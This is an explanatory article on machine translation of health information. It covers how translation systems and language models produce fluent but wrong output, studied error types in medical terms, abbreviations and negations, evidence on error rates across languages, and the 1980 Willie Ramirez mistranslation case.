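# Machine Translation of Health Information: Errors, Harms and Safeguards

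## Machine translation and its place in health communication

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software, whether a dedicated translation system or a general language model such as ChatGPT. Hospitals, health departments and patients use it for discharge instructions, vaccine notices and conversations in the clinic. Suppose a clinic texts a patient, "Hold your blood pressure tablets on the morning of the scan." In hospital English, to hold a drug is to skip it. The software translates "hold" in its everyday sense, and the Spanish version means "Keep up your blood pressure tablets on the morning of the scan." The patient reads only Spanish and takes the tablets, because the message is fluent and plausible for a clinic to send.

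In the United States, the people most exposed to such errors are those with limited English proficiency, the official term for people aged five and over who speak English less than "very well". USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* reports that, in the 2025 census survey, 74.2 million people spoke another language at home and 63.1% of them spoke English very well, which leaves about 27.4 million with limited proficiency. Some guides still give an older figure of 25.6 million, including Youdelman and de Kervor's *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (2025).

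The survey question covers only speaking, but it seems to be a fair proxy for the ability to read a printed leaflet. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), cites a comparison with a 2003 literacy test, in which people who rated their English as only "well" averaged a "basic" reading score. Spanish speakers make up about 64% of people with limited English proficiency. The other ten million or so speak Chinese, Vietnamese, Korean, Tagalog, Arabic, Russian and dozens of other languages, and machine translation does not work equally well for all of them. KFF, a health research organisation, reports in *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) that 30% of the adults with limited English proficiency it surveyed said they had had trouble understanding a health provider's instructions in the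 past three years.

### How the software produces a translation

A modern system first cuts the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word may be one token, while a rare drug name may break into four or five. A neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, then computes a probability for every token that could come next in the translation. The system picks a likely one, adds it to the output and computes again, now from the source plus everything it has produced so far. It goes on until it produces a token that marks the end. If x is the source and y the translation, the probability of the whole translation is a product of these steps:

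p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers set the network's adjustable numbers by training it on enormous numbers of existing sentences, without looking up words in a medical dictionary. They adjust these numbers slightly each time the network gives too little probability to the token that came next.

Dedicated neural systems and large language models differ mainly in what they learn from. A dedicated system usually has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which produces the translation. It learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their human translations. A large language model learns to continue text of every kind, most of it in one language at a time, and translates when a user prompts it to. It can work with far less parallel text. In the German-to-English experiments of *Salute the Classic* (2024), the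 smaller version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta, did best with 100,000 sentence pairs and got worse with millions more, whereas the best dedicated system had learned from ten million pairs.

The boundary between the two has since blurred. Google Translate began in 2006 by using statistics on how often words and short phrases occur, and moved to neural networks in 2016, as Google's Rose Yao recounts in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026). In December 2025 (the date given in Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*), Google began using its Gemini language models to translate between English and nearly 20 other languages, at first in the United States and India. The product name therefore covers three technologies, and a test result from 2020 can't be assumed to apply to the service in 2026.

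### Why a wrong translation can read well

Evaluators have long scored translations separately for adequacy, which is how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency, which is how naturally it reads, whether or not its meaning is right. A patient who cannot read the source can judge a translation's fluency but not its adequacy.

A little probability theory shows how the two come apart. By Bayes' rule,

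p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

The source is fixed, so p(x) is the same for every candidate translation, and the comparison depends only on p(x | y), how well the source fits the candidate's meaning, and p(y), how common such a sentence is in the target language. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) treats these as a model's versions of accuracy and fluency. To use invented numbers for the earlier invented message, suppose "hold your tablets" fits the meaning "skip your tablets" twice as well as it fits "keep up your tablets", but sentences of the "keep up" kind are five times as common in Spanish text. The wrong translation is then two and a half times as probable as the right one. The same arithmetic applies to the probabilities a neural system has learned, although the system does not compute the two factors separately.

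Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, describe an extreme case in which a system ignores its input and outputs random, well-written text in the target language. The output is perfectly natural but useless as a translation. They also argue that accuracy and naturalness conflict among the best systems. They define A(N) as the best accuracy any system can reach while its naturalness stays at N or above, and prove that A(N) never rises as N rises. This is close to true by definition, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. The claim of a conflict depends on their further argument that the most accurate system will almost never also be perfectly natural. In their example, the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which is natural but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, or as "My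 female teacher is nice", which keeps that fact but sounds odd.

This is no reason to be especially suspicious of smooth sentences. Well short of the limit, accuracy and naturalness tend to improve together, and Flamich and colleagues measure naturalness over a system's whole output, not sentence by sentence. Machine translation also isn't always fluent. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated neural system. Professional translators rated its Somali output 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.79 for human translations, so the awkward wording would have given Somali readers some warning of possible errors.

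### Why quality depends on the language and the subject

A low-resource language has little digital text and therefore little training data. Most languages are in this position. The *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) counts around 7,000 spoken languages and finds that almost all pairs of them lack significant training material. The material that exists is often noisy or comes from a narrow field, and for some languages even the tools that identify a page's language are unreliable. There is no agreed cut-off for calling a language low-resource. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages with more than 1% are high-resource, and those with less than 0.1% are low-resource. By this measure, Vietnamese is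 high-resource, while Tagalog and Haitian Creole are low-resource.

One study suggests that the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has narrowed. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents into eight languages and then back into English (back-translation), and a computer scored how similar the results were to the originals. On a scale where 1 means a match, the low-resource languages averaged 0.952 and the high-resource ones 0.948, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but the low-resource translations were measurably further from professional ones, and a similarity score over a long passage may hardly change when a single "not" is dropped. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question-answering, still shows a gap. It compares machine-translated questions with versions that experts had reviewed. Switching between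 the two versions changed the scores of 14 language models by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai and 3.8 in Swahili, more than in any of the better-resourced languages.

Machine translation can be poor even with plenty of text to learn from if the two languages differ greatly in structure. Chinese has as much text available as any language except English, yet Martos and colleagues found that Azure AI Translator was clearly worse than human translators in Chinese and about level with them on most measures in Spanish. They cite the difference between English and Chinese syntax as one known cause.

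Subject matter has a similar effect, because a word's likeliest translation depends on the kind of text the system has learned from. In *Salute the Classic*, a Llama 2 model tuned on medical text translated the German "Tatort", a crime scene, as the scene of an accident. Models tuned on other subjects turned the foil pack around a pipette into "slide wraps" and, more worryingly, "sterile packaging". The model also had difficulty with rare words. It got about 68% of words right when they had appeared a few thousand times in its training data, but only 35% when they had appeared three or four times, and it left out 13% of those rare words. A larger Llama 2 model had less trouble with unfamiliar subjects, but still had some. Llama 2 has long been superseded, so the percentages are out of date, but drug names and anatomical terms are still rare words.

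Machine translation also makes more errors on harder sentences. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016) found that the version of Google Translate then in use received the highest possible score for "Stop smoking" in both Spanish and Chinese, but scored lower as the English became more difficult.

### Four uses in health care

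Machine translation is called raw when an organisation publishes or hands over the output without any human check, and post-edited when a person corrects the output before use. Herrera-Espejel and Rach (2023), in *The Use of Machine Translation for Outreach and Health Communication*, reviewed 46 public health studies. Of the 40 that made the procedure clear, 30 dealt with raw output. They concluded that commercial systems were good enough only with mandatory post-editing.

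How practical it is to check a machine translation depends on its use. An error in a public notice, such as a vaccine page on a health department's website, can reach thousands of readers who have no one at hand to ask. Such a notice is also the easiest text to check, because one careful post-edit serves every reader. But many sites use a plug-in that translates pages on demand, which leaves no fixed text for an editor to correct.

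Many hospitals have ready-made translated sheets on common diagnoses, but these don't cover instructions written for one patient. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling a patient to come to the eye clinic at 8 am on Thursday and bring their records from the other hospital. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases and more commonly several days. The patient is about to go home, so clinicians are clearly under pressure to hand over raw machine translation.

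In a clinic conversation, the software has to translate in both directions and usually has to recognise speech first, which adds another source of error, but the two people can ask again if something is unclear. Zahra Rahimi, who came to the United States from Afghanistan as a teenager, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that she used Google Translate to explain symptoms to a doctor on her family's behalf, and that both sides grew frustrated when they could not find the right words. Newer tools are much faster. The model in Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* handles more than 70 languages and translates before the speaker has finished, which leaves no time for a third person to check the translation.

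Staff also use machine translation to read foreign text, such as a vaccination record from abroad or a research paper. *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation* (Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan, 2020) distinguishes taking in information this way from sending it out. Staff have medical training and know that a machine produced the text, so they should notice an absurd dose, but they may miss a wrong dose that is plausible.

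### Potentially harmful errors and observed injuries

Since a misspelt greeting and a missing "not" are hardly equal, studies of medical translation usually rate how serious each error is. Martos and colleagues used a five-point scale on which low scores are bad:

| Score | Expected effect | Example from the study |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | Harms patient | A nasogastric tube, to be checked before each feed, became a "test tube" |
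| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the cardiologist, became unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear effect | "Lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | "On-call" dropped out of a line that still gave the right doctor and number |

Scores of 1 to 3 counted as clinically impactful. The ratings are judgements, and another rater might have scored some examples differently. Lethargy in a small child, for instance, can be a sign of serious illness, so another rater might have given that example a lower score.

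Studies also differ in who judges the translations. In Martos and colleagues' test, professional translators scored the translations and referred doubtful cases to paediatricians. Taira and colleagues asked bilingual volunteers from outside health care to explain each translated instruction aloud in English, and a doctor or nurse practitioner rated the severity based on that explanation. The volunteers were more like real patients than professional translators are, but they had lived in the United States for 23 years on average and all read English, so they may have understood more than a newcomer would.

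Cut-offs for poor translations differ as well. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classed a translation as substandard if it scored 3 or lower on any of five qualities, a broader criterion than harm alone. The unit of counting also affects the error rate. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 41% of the short sections of the Vietnamese machine translations, but in 82% of the complete instruction sheets, because each sheet has several sections and an error in any of them counts against the whole sheet.

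All these scales measure potentially harmful errors, which are those that raters judge could injure a patient who acted on them. No patient received the translations being tested. An injury is observed only if a patient receives a translation, believes it, acts on it and is harmed, and someone then traces the harm to the wording. Often a pharmacist notices the error, or a daughter reads the English sheet, before the patient is harmed. A patient can also get worse after following a bad instruction without anyone comparing the translation with the original.

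## How medical terms, acronyms and negations are mistranslated

Before anyone can rate how dangerous a translation error is, someone who reads both languages has to find it by comparing the output with the source. Researchers then sort the errors by type and look for their causes. This whole process, called error analysis, is slow, and for some languages hardly anyone is available to do it, but it can catch a dropped word that barely changes a similarity score.

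### Six types of error in Amharic and Tigrinya

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, produced what they believe is the first classification of health translation errors for low-resource languages. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences into Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, and the related Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Each language had 500 sentences, half from World Health Organization (WHO) health pages and half from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital.

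A native speaker of each language judged whether every translation was adequate and rated its clinical risk, from insignificant to life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages then went through the labels, and the group settled disagreements in weekly meetings. All three raters are authors of the paper, and the physician saw the existing labels before judging, so the ratings are not independent opinions. The group sorted the errors into six types:

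| Type of error | English source | Meaning of the translation |
|--|--|--|
| Medical terms and procedures | "antivenom" | "anti-nutrients" |
| Omission | "strict non-weight bearing" | "strict weight bearing" |
| Synonyms | "masses", meaning lumps | "collection" |
| Word order and tense | "you required blood cell transfusion" | "you will require blood cell transfusion" |
| Figurative language | "aim to wean down this medication" | "aim to cut off breasts" |
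| Measurement units | "5 pounds" | "5 kilograms" |

Medical terms caused most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Google Translate left some terms in English, spelled others in the local script, dropped some and replaced others with different words. A replacement is hardest to notice when it is also a medical term. In Tigrinya, "gonorrhea" became "diabetes", "smallpox" became "syphilis" and "fever" became "coughing". In Amharic, a blood count became blood pressure.

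Some of these replacements were systematic. The Tigrinya output used "insecticide" for "antibiotic" in text from both sources, so one patient would have read that the hospital had given them insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to take by mouth. Most people would question that, but a reader who sees the same odd word in a second leaflet may start to think it is correct.

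Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, because the missing words were often essential. Google Translate dropped the drug's name from an instruction to take 500 mg twice a day for a week. It cut another message off after "Thankfully", losing the news that the patient was moving to a rehabilitation unit. On a WHO page about syphilis in pregnancy it left out "adverse" before "birth outcomes", so that untreated syphilis seemed simply to lead to births. A dose without a drug at least looks wrong, whereas losing "non-" from "non-weight bearing" leaves a normal instruction that could send someone walking on a broken leg. (To comply with the hospital's data licence, Nigatu and colleagues reworded the discharge examples and changed drug names and doses. The kinds of error are real, but the details are not.)

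The original instruction told a patient to alert the doctor if their weight went above a limit of 5 pounds, presumably 5 pounds gained. The translation changed the limit to 5 kilograms, which is about 11 pounds. Doctors give such warnings to people with heart failure, who can retain fluid quickly, and anyone who followed the translation would call much later than intended. The software has probably learned that translators often replace "pounds" with "kilograms", without learning to convert the number.

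The remaining two types come from differences between the languages. English puts the verb between subject and object, while Tigrinya and usually Amharic put it at the end, so the software has to rearrange nearly every sentence. To wean a patient off a drug is to lower the dose gradually, but Google Translate used the verb's older sense of ending breastfeeding. NLLB, an open translation system from Meta that the researchers tried first, similarly mistranslated "around the clock" as "every hour" in an instruction to take an antibiotic every seven hours.

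Altogether, 46.6% of the discharge-summary translations were inadequate, compared with 38.5% of those from the WHO pages. Serious errors were also more common in the discharge summaries, where more than 17% of the mistranslations in each language carried a high clinical risk. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, only one sentence from the WHO pages had a life-threatening error, compared with 7.75% of those from the discharge summaries. This is probably partly because WHO pages are edited and written for the public, while discharge summaries contain many hospital phrases such as "bowel regimen", which Google Translate rendered literally and which made no sense in Amharic.

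Nigatu and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult sentences, so none of these figures is an everyday error rate. They scored candidate sentences by back-translation and drew from three bands of similarity, one of them below 0.35 out of 1. Ordinary text presumably contains far fewer sentences that translate so badly. They also selected sentences by the number of medical terms, with a threshold of seven per sentence, because medical terms had gone wrong most often in a pilot. This is a good way to collect many kinds of error, and it also helped with their later tests of rewording the English and translating through Arabic.

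### Words with several meanings, and false friends

The label "synonyms" is slightly misleading for the third type of error, which involves words with several meanings. The software picks a meaning that belongs to another subject. In Amharic, "stool" became something to sit on, and an instruction to apply a gauze dressing became "wear gasoline cloth". In Tigrinya, the iron in a list of nutrients became steel, and the "discharge" in the heading of a patient's discharge instructions became blood flowing out. A disease that had been "progressing" over the week, meaning getting worse, became one that was improving. This last error is much more dangerous than the gasoline one because a patient would want to believe it.

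Translation systems can choose the wrong meaning of a medical term because another meaning is more common in general training text. "Mass", for example, refers to a collection more often than to a lump. *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information* (Delfani, Temizöz and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem when it tested the version of Google Translate available in June 2023 on 100 sentences from the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), translated into Persian, Arabic, Turkish, Romanian and Spanish. One sentence, from a breathing exercise, told readers to pause after each "expiration and inspiration". The Persian translation used words meaning "expiry date" and "being inspired" instead of breathing out and breathing in.

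More context seems to help. Delfani and colleagues also translated a depression leaflet from the Royal College of Psychiatrists, using whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. Arabic, which had the most errors in the single sentences, had only minor mistakes with pronouns in the leaflet. However, the leaflet was a different text and may have been easier to translate into Arabic. Turkish, the best of the five languages on single sentences, was noticeably weaker on the leaflet, mainly because of the bullet points.

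A false friend is a word that looks like a word in another language but means something else. The Spanish "embarazada" means pregnant, and "constipado" usually means having a cold. People who half know a language mistranslate such words, as in the best-known medical case, where a person took "intoxicado" to mean "intoxicated". Translation software should rarely make this mistake with common words, because its training text pairs "embarazada" with "pregnant" many thousands of times.

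Machine translation can replace a rare term with a common one that looks similar. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used DeepL, a commercial translation service, to translate 310 German radiology reports into English, and eight radiologists corrected the results. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung" as "multiple sclerosis". The German word means increased hardening, typically of bone, while multiple sclerosis is a disease of the brain and spinal cord. The rare compound resembles the name of a very common diagnosis, and a system that generates probable sentences will tend to produce the diagnosis. DeepL also translated changes in the brain's white matter as "medullary" changes, probably because the German "Mark" can refer to white matter or to a medulla. These errors occurred even though German and English both have plenty of text for training translation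 systems. The radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, so a report with an invented diagnosis may sit among many that are fine.

General language models have made such mistakes too. In a few trial sentences from Nigatu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated "antivenoms" into Amharic as "poisonous medicines", and "ticks", the parasites that carry Lyme disease, as editions of a publication. It also produced words that do not exist in Amharic, much as Google Translate had produced the nonexistent Spanish word "desadyectada" for "maladjusted".

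### Acronyms and other abbreviations

Strictly speaking, an acronym is an abbreviation pronounced as a word, such as AIDS, but most people also use the term for PT or MRI. Translation software makes three main errors with abbreviations. It may expand the letters wrongly, fail to replace them with the ones readers know, or leave them unchanged when readers need a translation.

Many abbreviations have more than one expansion. Saeed (2026), in *AI Translation of English Abbreviations into Arabic*, gives the example of PT, which may mean physical therapy in a clinical note but means prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, in a haematology report. The system chooses between them by the same arithmetic as for "hold your tablets", but here the surrounding words can outweigh the more common meaning. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that PT stands for physical therapy twenty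 times as often as for prothrombin time in the training text. In "PT ordered for Tuesday", the other words fit both meanings equally well, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 in favour of physical therapy. In "PT 14 seconds", the word "seconds" may be a thousand times as likely to follow the blood test as the therapy. The odds are then 1,000 ÷ 20, or 50 to 1 in favour of the blood test.

Clinical notes are often closer to the Tuesday example, because clinicians write them for colleagues who already know the patient. Even readers of the original can misunderstand them. For *Prevalence and risk factors for dangerous abbreviations in Malaysian electronic clinical notes* (2023), researchers marked up the abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries from Malaysia, where doctors write largely in English. Three doctors rated the ambiguous ones by how much harm a misreading could do. Machine translation adds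 another step at which an abbreviation can be misread, and the software cannot check the meaning with ward staff.

Saeed had ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, translate five medical abbreviations into Arabic, each once in a sentence with no medical clues and once in a sentence with several. Without clues, the two systems left the English letters in place in seven of the ten translations and expanded them wrongly in the other three. Perplexity turned DI, for diabetes insipidus, into "distribution index". With clues, all ten translations had the right meaning.

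Saeed judged some of the translations harshly. Both systems translated CI as "confidence interval" in the sentence "The table displays CI alongside other statistical values". Saeed had meant cardiac index, a measure of how much blood the heart pumps relative to body size, but a human translator would surely have chosen confidence interval too. The test was also very small and used sentences written for the purpose, and the Arabic printed for one of them, on hormone replacement therapy, translates a different English sentence. Still, the results for the two sets of sentences clearly differ.

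Even an abbreviation with only one meaning may need different letters in another language. AIDS is SIDA in French and Spanish, HIV is VIH, and an MRI scan is an IRM in French. No rule connects the two sets of letters, so a system has to learn each pair, and it may apply what it has learned inconsistently. In the Turkish version of the depression leaflet, Delfani and colleagues found that Google Translate translated "cognitive behavioural therapy" correctly but left "CBT" in brackets after it. Elsewhere in the leaflet, it translated "CBT programmes" as "BDT programları", with the right Turkish letters. A reader could easily conclude that CBT and BDT were two different treatments.

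Leaving an abbreviation untranslated can also cause trouble for professionals. For *Use of machine translation in healthcare settings*, Taylor-Stilgoe, of the University of Surrey, searched 4,900 French and 1,000 Spanish clinical cases for abbreviations and put the sentences through Google Translate into English. One French sentence reported a low platelet count found by an "NFS", a full blood count, which British doctors call an FBC and American doctors a CBC. Google Translate kept "NFS", so the English reader learns that platelets are low but not which test was done. The translation also kept a probable slip by the French author, who gave the count as 87,000 per millilitre, although laboratories normally count platelets per microlitre.

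*An Exploration of Risk in the Use of MT in Healthcare Settings* (2023) describes the next step, which was to interview UK healthcare staff about translated examples that contained risky errors. In Taylor-Stilgoe's pilot, every participant had difficulty spotting the errors, including a medical professional with more than 20 years' experience. Delfani and colleagues, one of whom is Taylor-Stilgoe, write that this research found staff largely unaware of the errors machine translation can introduce, particularly with abbreviations. Those errors are easy to miss because English medicine has so many abbreviations that a doctor who sees "NFS" may assume it comes from another specialty.

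But leaving an English term in place is not always an error. Anyaegbuna and colleagues looked for 213 English medical terms in translations by the four 2025 models in their study. On average, 68% of the terms were left unchanged in Tagalog, compared with 21% in Spanish and 17% in Russian. Medical Tagalog borrows heavily from English, so much of this may be what patients expect. In Haitian Creole, though, the translations that kept more English also scored lower for meaning. The count is rough, since it would include words such as "hepatitis" that are spelled the same in English and Spanish.

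Newer systems still mistranslate abbreviations. Seibold and colleagues classified the errors that several current translation systems and language models made in 30 of the radiology reports, and abbreviations were one of the recurring categories. The researchers had left the abbreviations as the radiologists wrote them.

A few letters can change the meaning of a health notice such as "Do not get the MMR shot while you are pregnant." MMR stands for measles, mumps and rubella, and the vaccine is abbreviated SRP in much of Latin America. Doctors do not give it during pregnancy because it contains live, weakened viruses. All the translations in this table are invented examples rather than the output of a translation system.

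| Failure | The Spanish notice, put back into English | Possible effect on a pregnant reader |
|--|--|--|
| Wrong expansion | "Do not get the maternal mortality ratio shot while you are pregnant." | She is alarmed and asks someone |
| Wrong meaning of "shot" | "Do not get the MMR gunshot while you are pregnant." | She laughs and asks someone |
| Letters left in English | "Do not get the MMR shot while you are pregnant." | Her vaccination card says SRP, and she does not connect the two |
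| Letters changed in one place only | "SRP" in the heading, "MMR" in the sentence | She thinks there are two vaccines and avoids one |
| Abbreviation dropped | "Do not get the shot while you are pregnant." | She also refuses the flu vaccine, which doctors recommend in pregnancy |
| Wrong vaccine | "Do not get the whooping cough shot while you are pregnant." | She refuses another recommended vaccine |
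| Negation dropped | "Get the MMR shot while you are pregnant." | She asks for the vaccine she should avoid |

A translation could plausibly name the wrong vaccine by getting a single adjective wrong, because Spanish speakers call MMR the "triple viral" and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough the "triple bacteriana". The reader would have no reason to suspect the resulting sentence. A nurse would probably catch this error before the injection, but if a mistranslation leads a patient to decide against a vaccine, no one may ever hear about it.

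### Lost, added and misplaced negations

Current models rarely lose a "not" when translating simple sentences between well-resourced languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on short sentences such as "She is not at the store." From English into Vietnamese, five of the models kept the negation in all 100 sentences, and the sixth kept it in 96. From French or Vietnamese into English, no model lost the negation in more than three sentences out of 100.

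Translations from Chinese into English seemed to lose the negation more often, in up to 11 of every 100, but most of these were probably false alarms. The checking program looked for words such as "not" and missed negatives such as "unclear" and "dissatisfied". The researchers read the 49 apparent losses in another set of 600 translations from Chinese and found that 44 had kept the negative meaning with words like these, leaving five possible failures, or fewer than one in 100.

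The test was deliberately easy, with every sentence having a single clause and a plain "not" or its equivalent, without words such as "never". Nguyen and colleagues also tested longer sentences, after removing any whose negation was ambiguous, and the models did slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones.

In medical instructions, the negation is often part of another word. In the sentences that Nigatu and colleagues tested, Google Translate dropped the negation from "non-weight bearing", and advice to "immobilize the person completely" became advice to move the person completely. In the Persian output that Delfani and colleagues examined, a statement that the diet of people with depression should "completely exclude" alcohol, coffee and other items became a statement that it should completely include them. A program that checks whether each "not" in the source was translated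 would miss all three errors, because none of the English sentences contains "not".

A translation can also keep a negative word but apply it to the wrong part of the sentence. An Arabic translation turned "Practice yoga or meditation to avoid stress in life" into advice to avoid yoga and meditation. The depression leaflet's list of symptoms said that people "can't eat and lose weight". Human readers know that people who can't eat will lose weight, so they apply "can't" only to eating. The Romanian version said that they cannot eat and cannot lose weight.

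The most disturbing error in the leaflet turned symptoms into instructions. The original explained that people with depression lose their self-confidence, start to feel hopeless and may even feel suicidal. Part of the Persian version read as an order to lose confidence and kill yourself, and the Turkish version contained the same kind of error. In an English list of symptoms, "start to feel hopeless" has the same form as an order, whereas Persian and Turkish have different verb forms for descriptions and orders. Delfani and colleagues mainly blame the bullet points, which separate each verb from the "you" that would show it is a description. Without that word, the software has to select a verb form without a clear cue, and most verbs at the start of a bullet point in a health leaflet are instructions.

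In the radiology reports, Seibold and colleagues found some errors in negation and in expressions of doubt, but fewer than in terms and abbreviations. Together with the results for short sentences, this suggests that machine translation in well-resourced languages now gets terms and abbreviations wrong more often than it drops a "not".

### Errors in what patients write and say

People who might help patients also use machine translation to read what patients write, and informal writing is much harder to translate than a leaflet. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, studied how Google Translate translated Arabic posts about depression and suicide on Twitter, now X. They started with 20,000 posts that people had labelled as showing depression, suicidal thoughts or neither. To find translations that hid the writer's distress, they trained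 a program to recognise mental-health problems in about 150,000 English posts from Reddit, then ran it on the English translations. They examined by hand the posts that a human had labelled as depressed or suicidal but in whose translations the program found no sign of a problem.

They found about 2,200 mistranslations in this way and classed about 800 of them as critical, meaning that the English departed dangerously from what the author had written. The critical errors had these causes:

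| Cause | Share of critical errors | What the author wrote | Google Translate's version |
|--|--|--|--|
| Dialect | about a third | "I want to die now" | "My father is now dead" |
| Grammar | 25% | "I want to live by myself" | "I want to live for myself" |
| Spelling and punctuation | about 20% | "Oh brother, I want to commit suicide" | "My brother wants to commit suicide" |
| Vocabulary | 17% | "I have anxiety" | "I feel tight" |
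| Dropped words | 7% | "I wish to kill myself" | "I kill myself" |

A dialect word can be a false friend within a single language. In Gulf Arabic, the word for "I want" is spelled the same as the standard word for "my father". Written Arabic also usually omits short vowels, so the same written word can mean "appetite" or "the same". A post about having no appetite even for food was translated as "Even the food is not the same as eating".

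In one type of grammatical error, Google Translate added a negation. Arabic has a particle that normally means "no" but can also add emphasis, and some people used it in their posts to stress that they wanted to die. Google Translate rendered every such statement as meaning that they did not. Someone screening the posts in English would therefore be wrongly reassured about the people who had expressed the wish most strongly.

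At least one error would instead have made the writers look like a threat to others, by turning a common phrase about wanting to die and "be released" into "I want to die and kill you". The program would tend to miss errors like this because it picked out translations in which the distress had disappeared. The shares in the table therefore describe only the errors it could find, and a different search might have produced a different mix.

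Many of the critical errors involved only a word or two. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a translation is to a correct one, averaged 0.91 out of 1 on these posts, although every translation contained a critical error. Most other measures gave lower scores overall, but their scores also tended to be high when the only error was in a preposition or a negative particle.

Interpreting software can register spoken words wrongly before it translates them. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* tested an application that registered the English words "little one" as "Italy won", which made the French translation of the whole paragraph wrong. Wrongly registered words were more common than omissions or additions, and were often due to a speaker's dialect or slightly unclear pronunciation. Speakers caught all the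 resulting misinterpretations by checking a transcript in their own language.

### From types of error to error rates

A collection of errors shows how common they are only if the researchers know how much text they searched and chose it without regard to difficulty. The pilot by Nigatu and colleagues comes closer to this than their main study. They used Google Translate to translate 50 randomly chosen discharge sentences into five languages. In Arabic, three of the 50 translations were inadequate, and none carried more than a moderate risk. The Hindi translations were somewhat worse. Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya, which have less training text, all had some life-threatening errors.

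The gap between languages therefore does not depend on choosing hard sentences. But 50 sentences are too few to measure rare errors. If a fraction p of all translations contains a life-threatening error, the chance of finding none in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. With p at 5.8%, that chance is about one in twenty. So even if a sample of 50 contains no life-threatening errors, the system could still make one in about one in 17 sentences.

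In the 100 NHS sentences, Delfani and colleagues counted nine critical errors in Arabic, seven in Romanian, three in Persian and none in Turkish or Spanish. Different native speakers judged each language, so some of the difference may come from how strict they were. The judges had a background in linguistics, and the researchers left it to later work to find out whether health professionals would consider the same errors dangerous.

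Even specialists disagree about how severe a translation error is. In the study by Seibold and colleagues, eight radiologists scored the same 30 translations, and their agreement was 0.078, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their corrected texts were much more alike, with a word-overlap score of 83 out of 100, partly because they all started from the same DeepL translation and changed little of it. A list of mistranslated words is therefore probably more reliable than the severity ratings that accompany it.

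Nor did any of these researchers follow patients who had received the translations, so these remain potentially harmful errors, not observed injuries.

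## Documented cases of patient harm

Coroners, courts and insurers have recorded injuries and deaths that followed misunderstandings between patients and staff who did not share a language. In most of the well-known cases, a person made the mistake or nobody translated at all, but writers on machine translation often cite them as warnings about software. *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated*, DeCamp's essay on translation software, opens with a mistake that people made in a Florida emergency room in 1980. The cause matters because better software would not help a patient whose hospital never tried to translate.

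### Mistranslations by people

Willie Ramirez was 18 when he collapsed on 22 January 1980. He had eaten a hamburger that day, and his Cuban family thought it had made him ill. According to Price-Wise's book about the case, *An Intoxicating Error*, they tried to explain to the emergency doctor that he was "intoxicado", which in Cuban Spanish means ill from something one has eaten. The doctors took this to mean that he was intoxicated. Clinical Monster's *Cyra Whaa?!* (2014), a post on an emergency medicine blog, instead says that Ramirez used the word himself before he lost consciousness, and that the paramedics told the hospital he was "intoxicated" and had possibly taken an overdose.

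He was bleeding into his brain, but his doctors treated him for an overdose for about two days. According to Clinical Monster, his drug tests were negative. He survived but was left quadriplegic. One claim in the lawsuit was that he could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him earlier, according to a 2008 article by Price-Wise quoted in *Intoxicado* (Zhang, 2017).

The misdiagnosis had causes other than the one mistranslated word usually blamed for Ramirez's paralysis. Price-Wise writes that the first physical examination also pointed to an overdose. Ramirez's girlfriend had mentioned that they had been arguing, which probably made a suicide attempt seem more likely. His family wrongly thought a hamburger had made him ill, so a correct translation would still have given the doctors a mistaken theory. But food poisoning is a poor explanation for a deep coma, and they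 might have kept looking for the cause.

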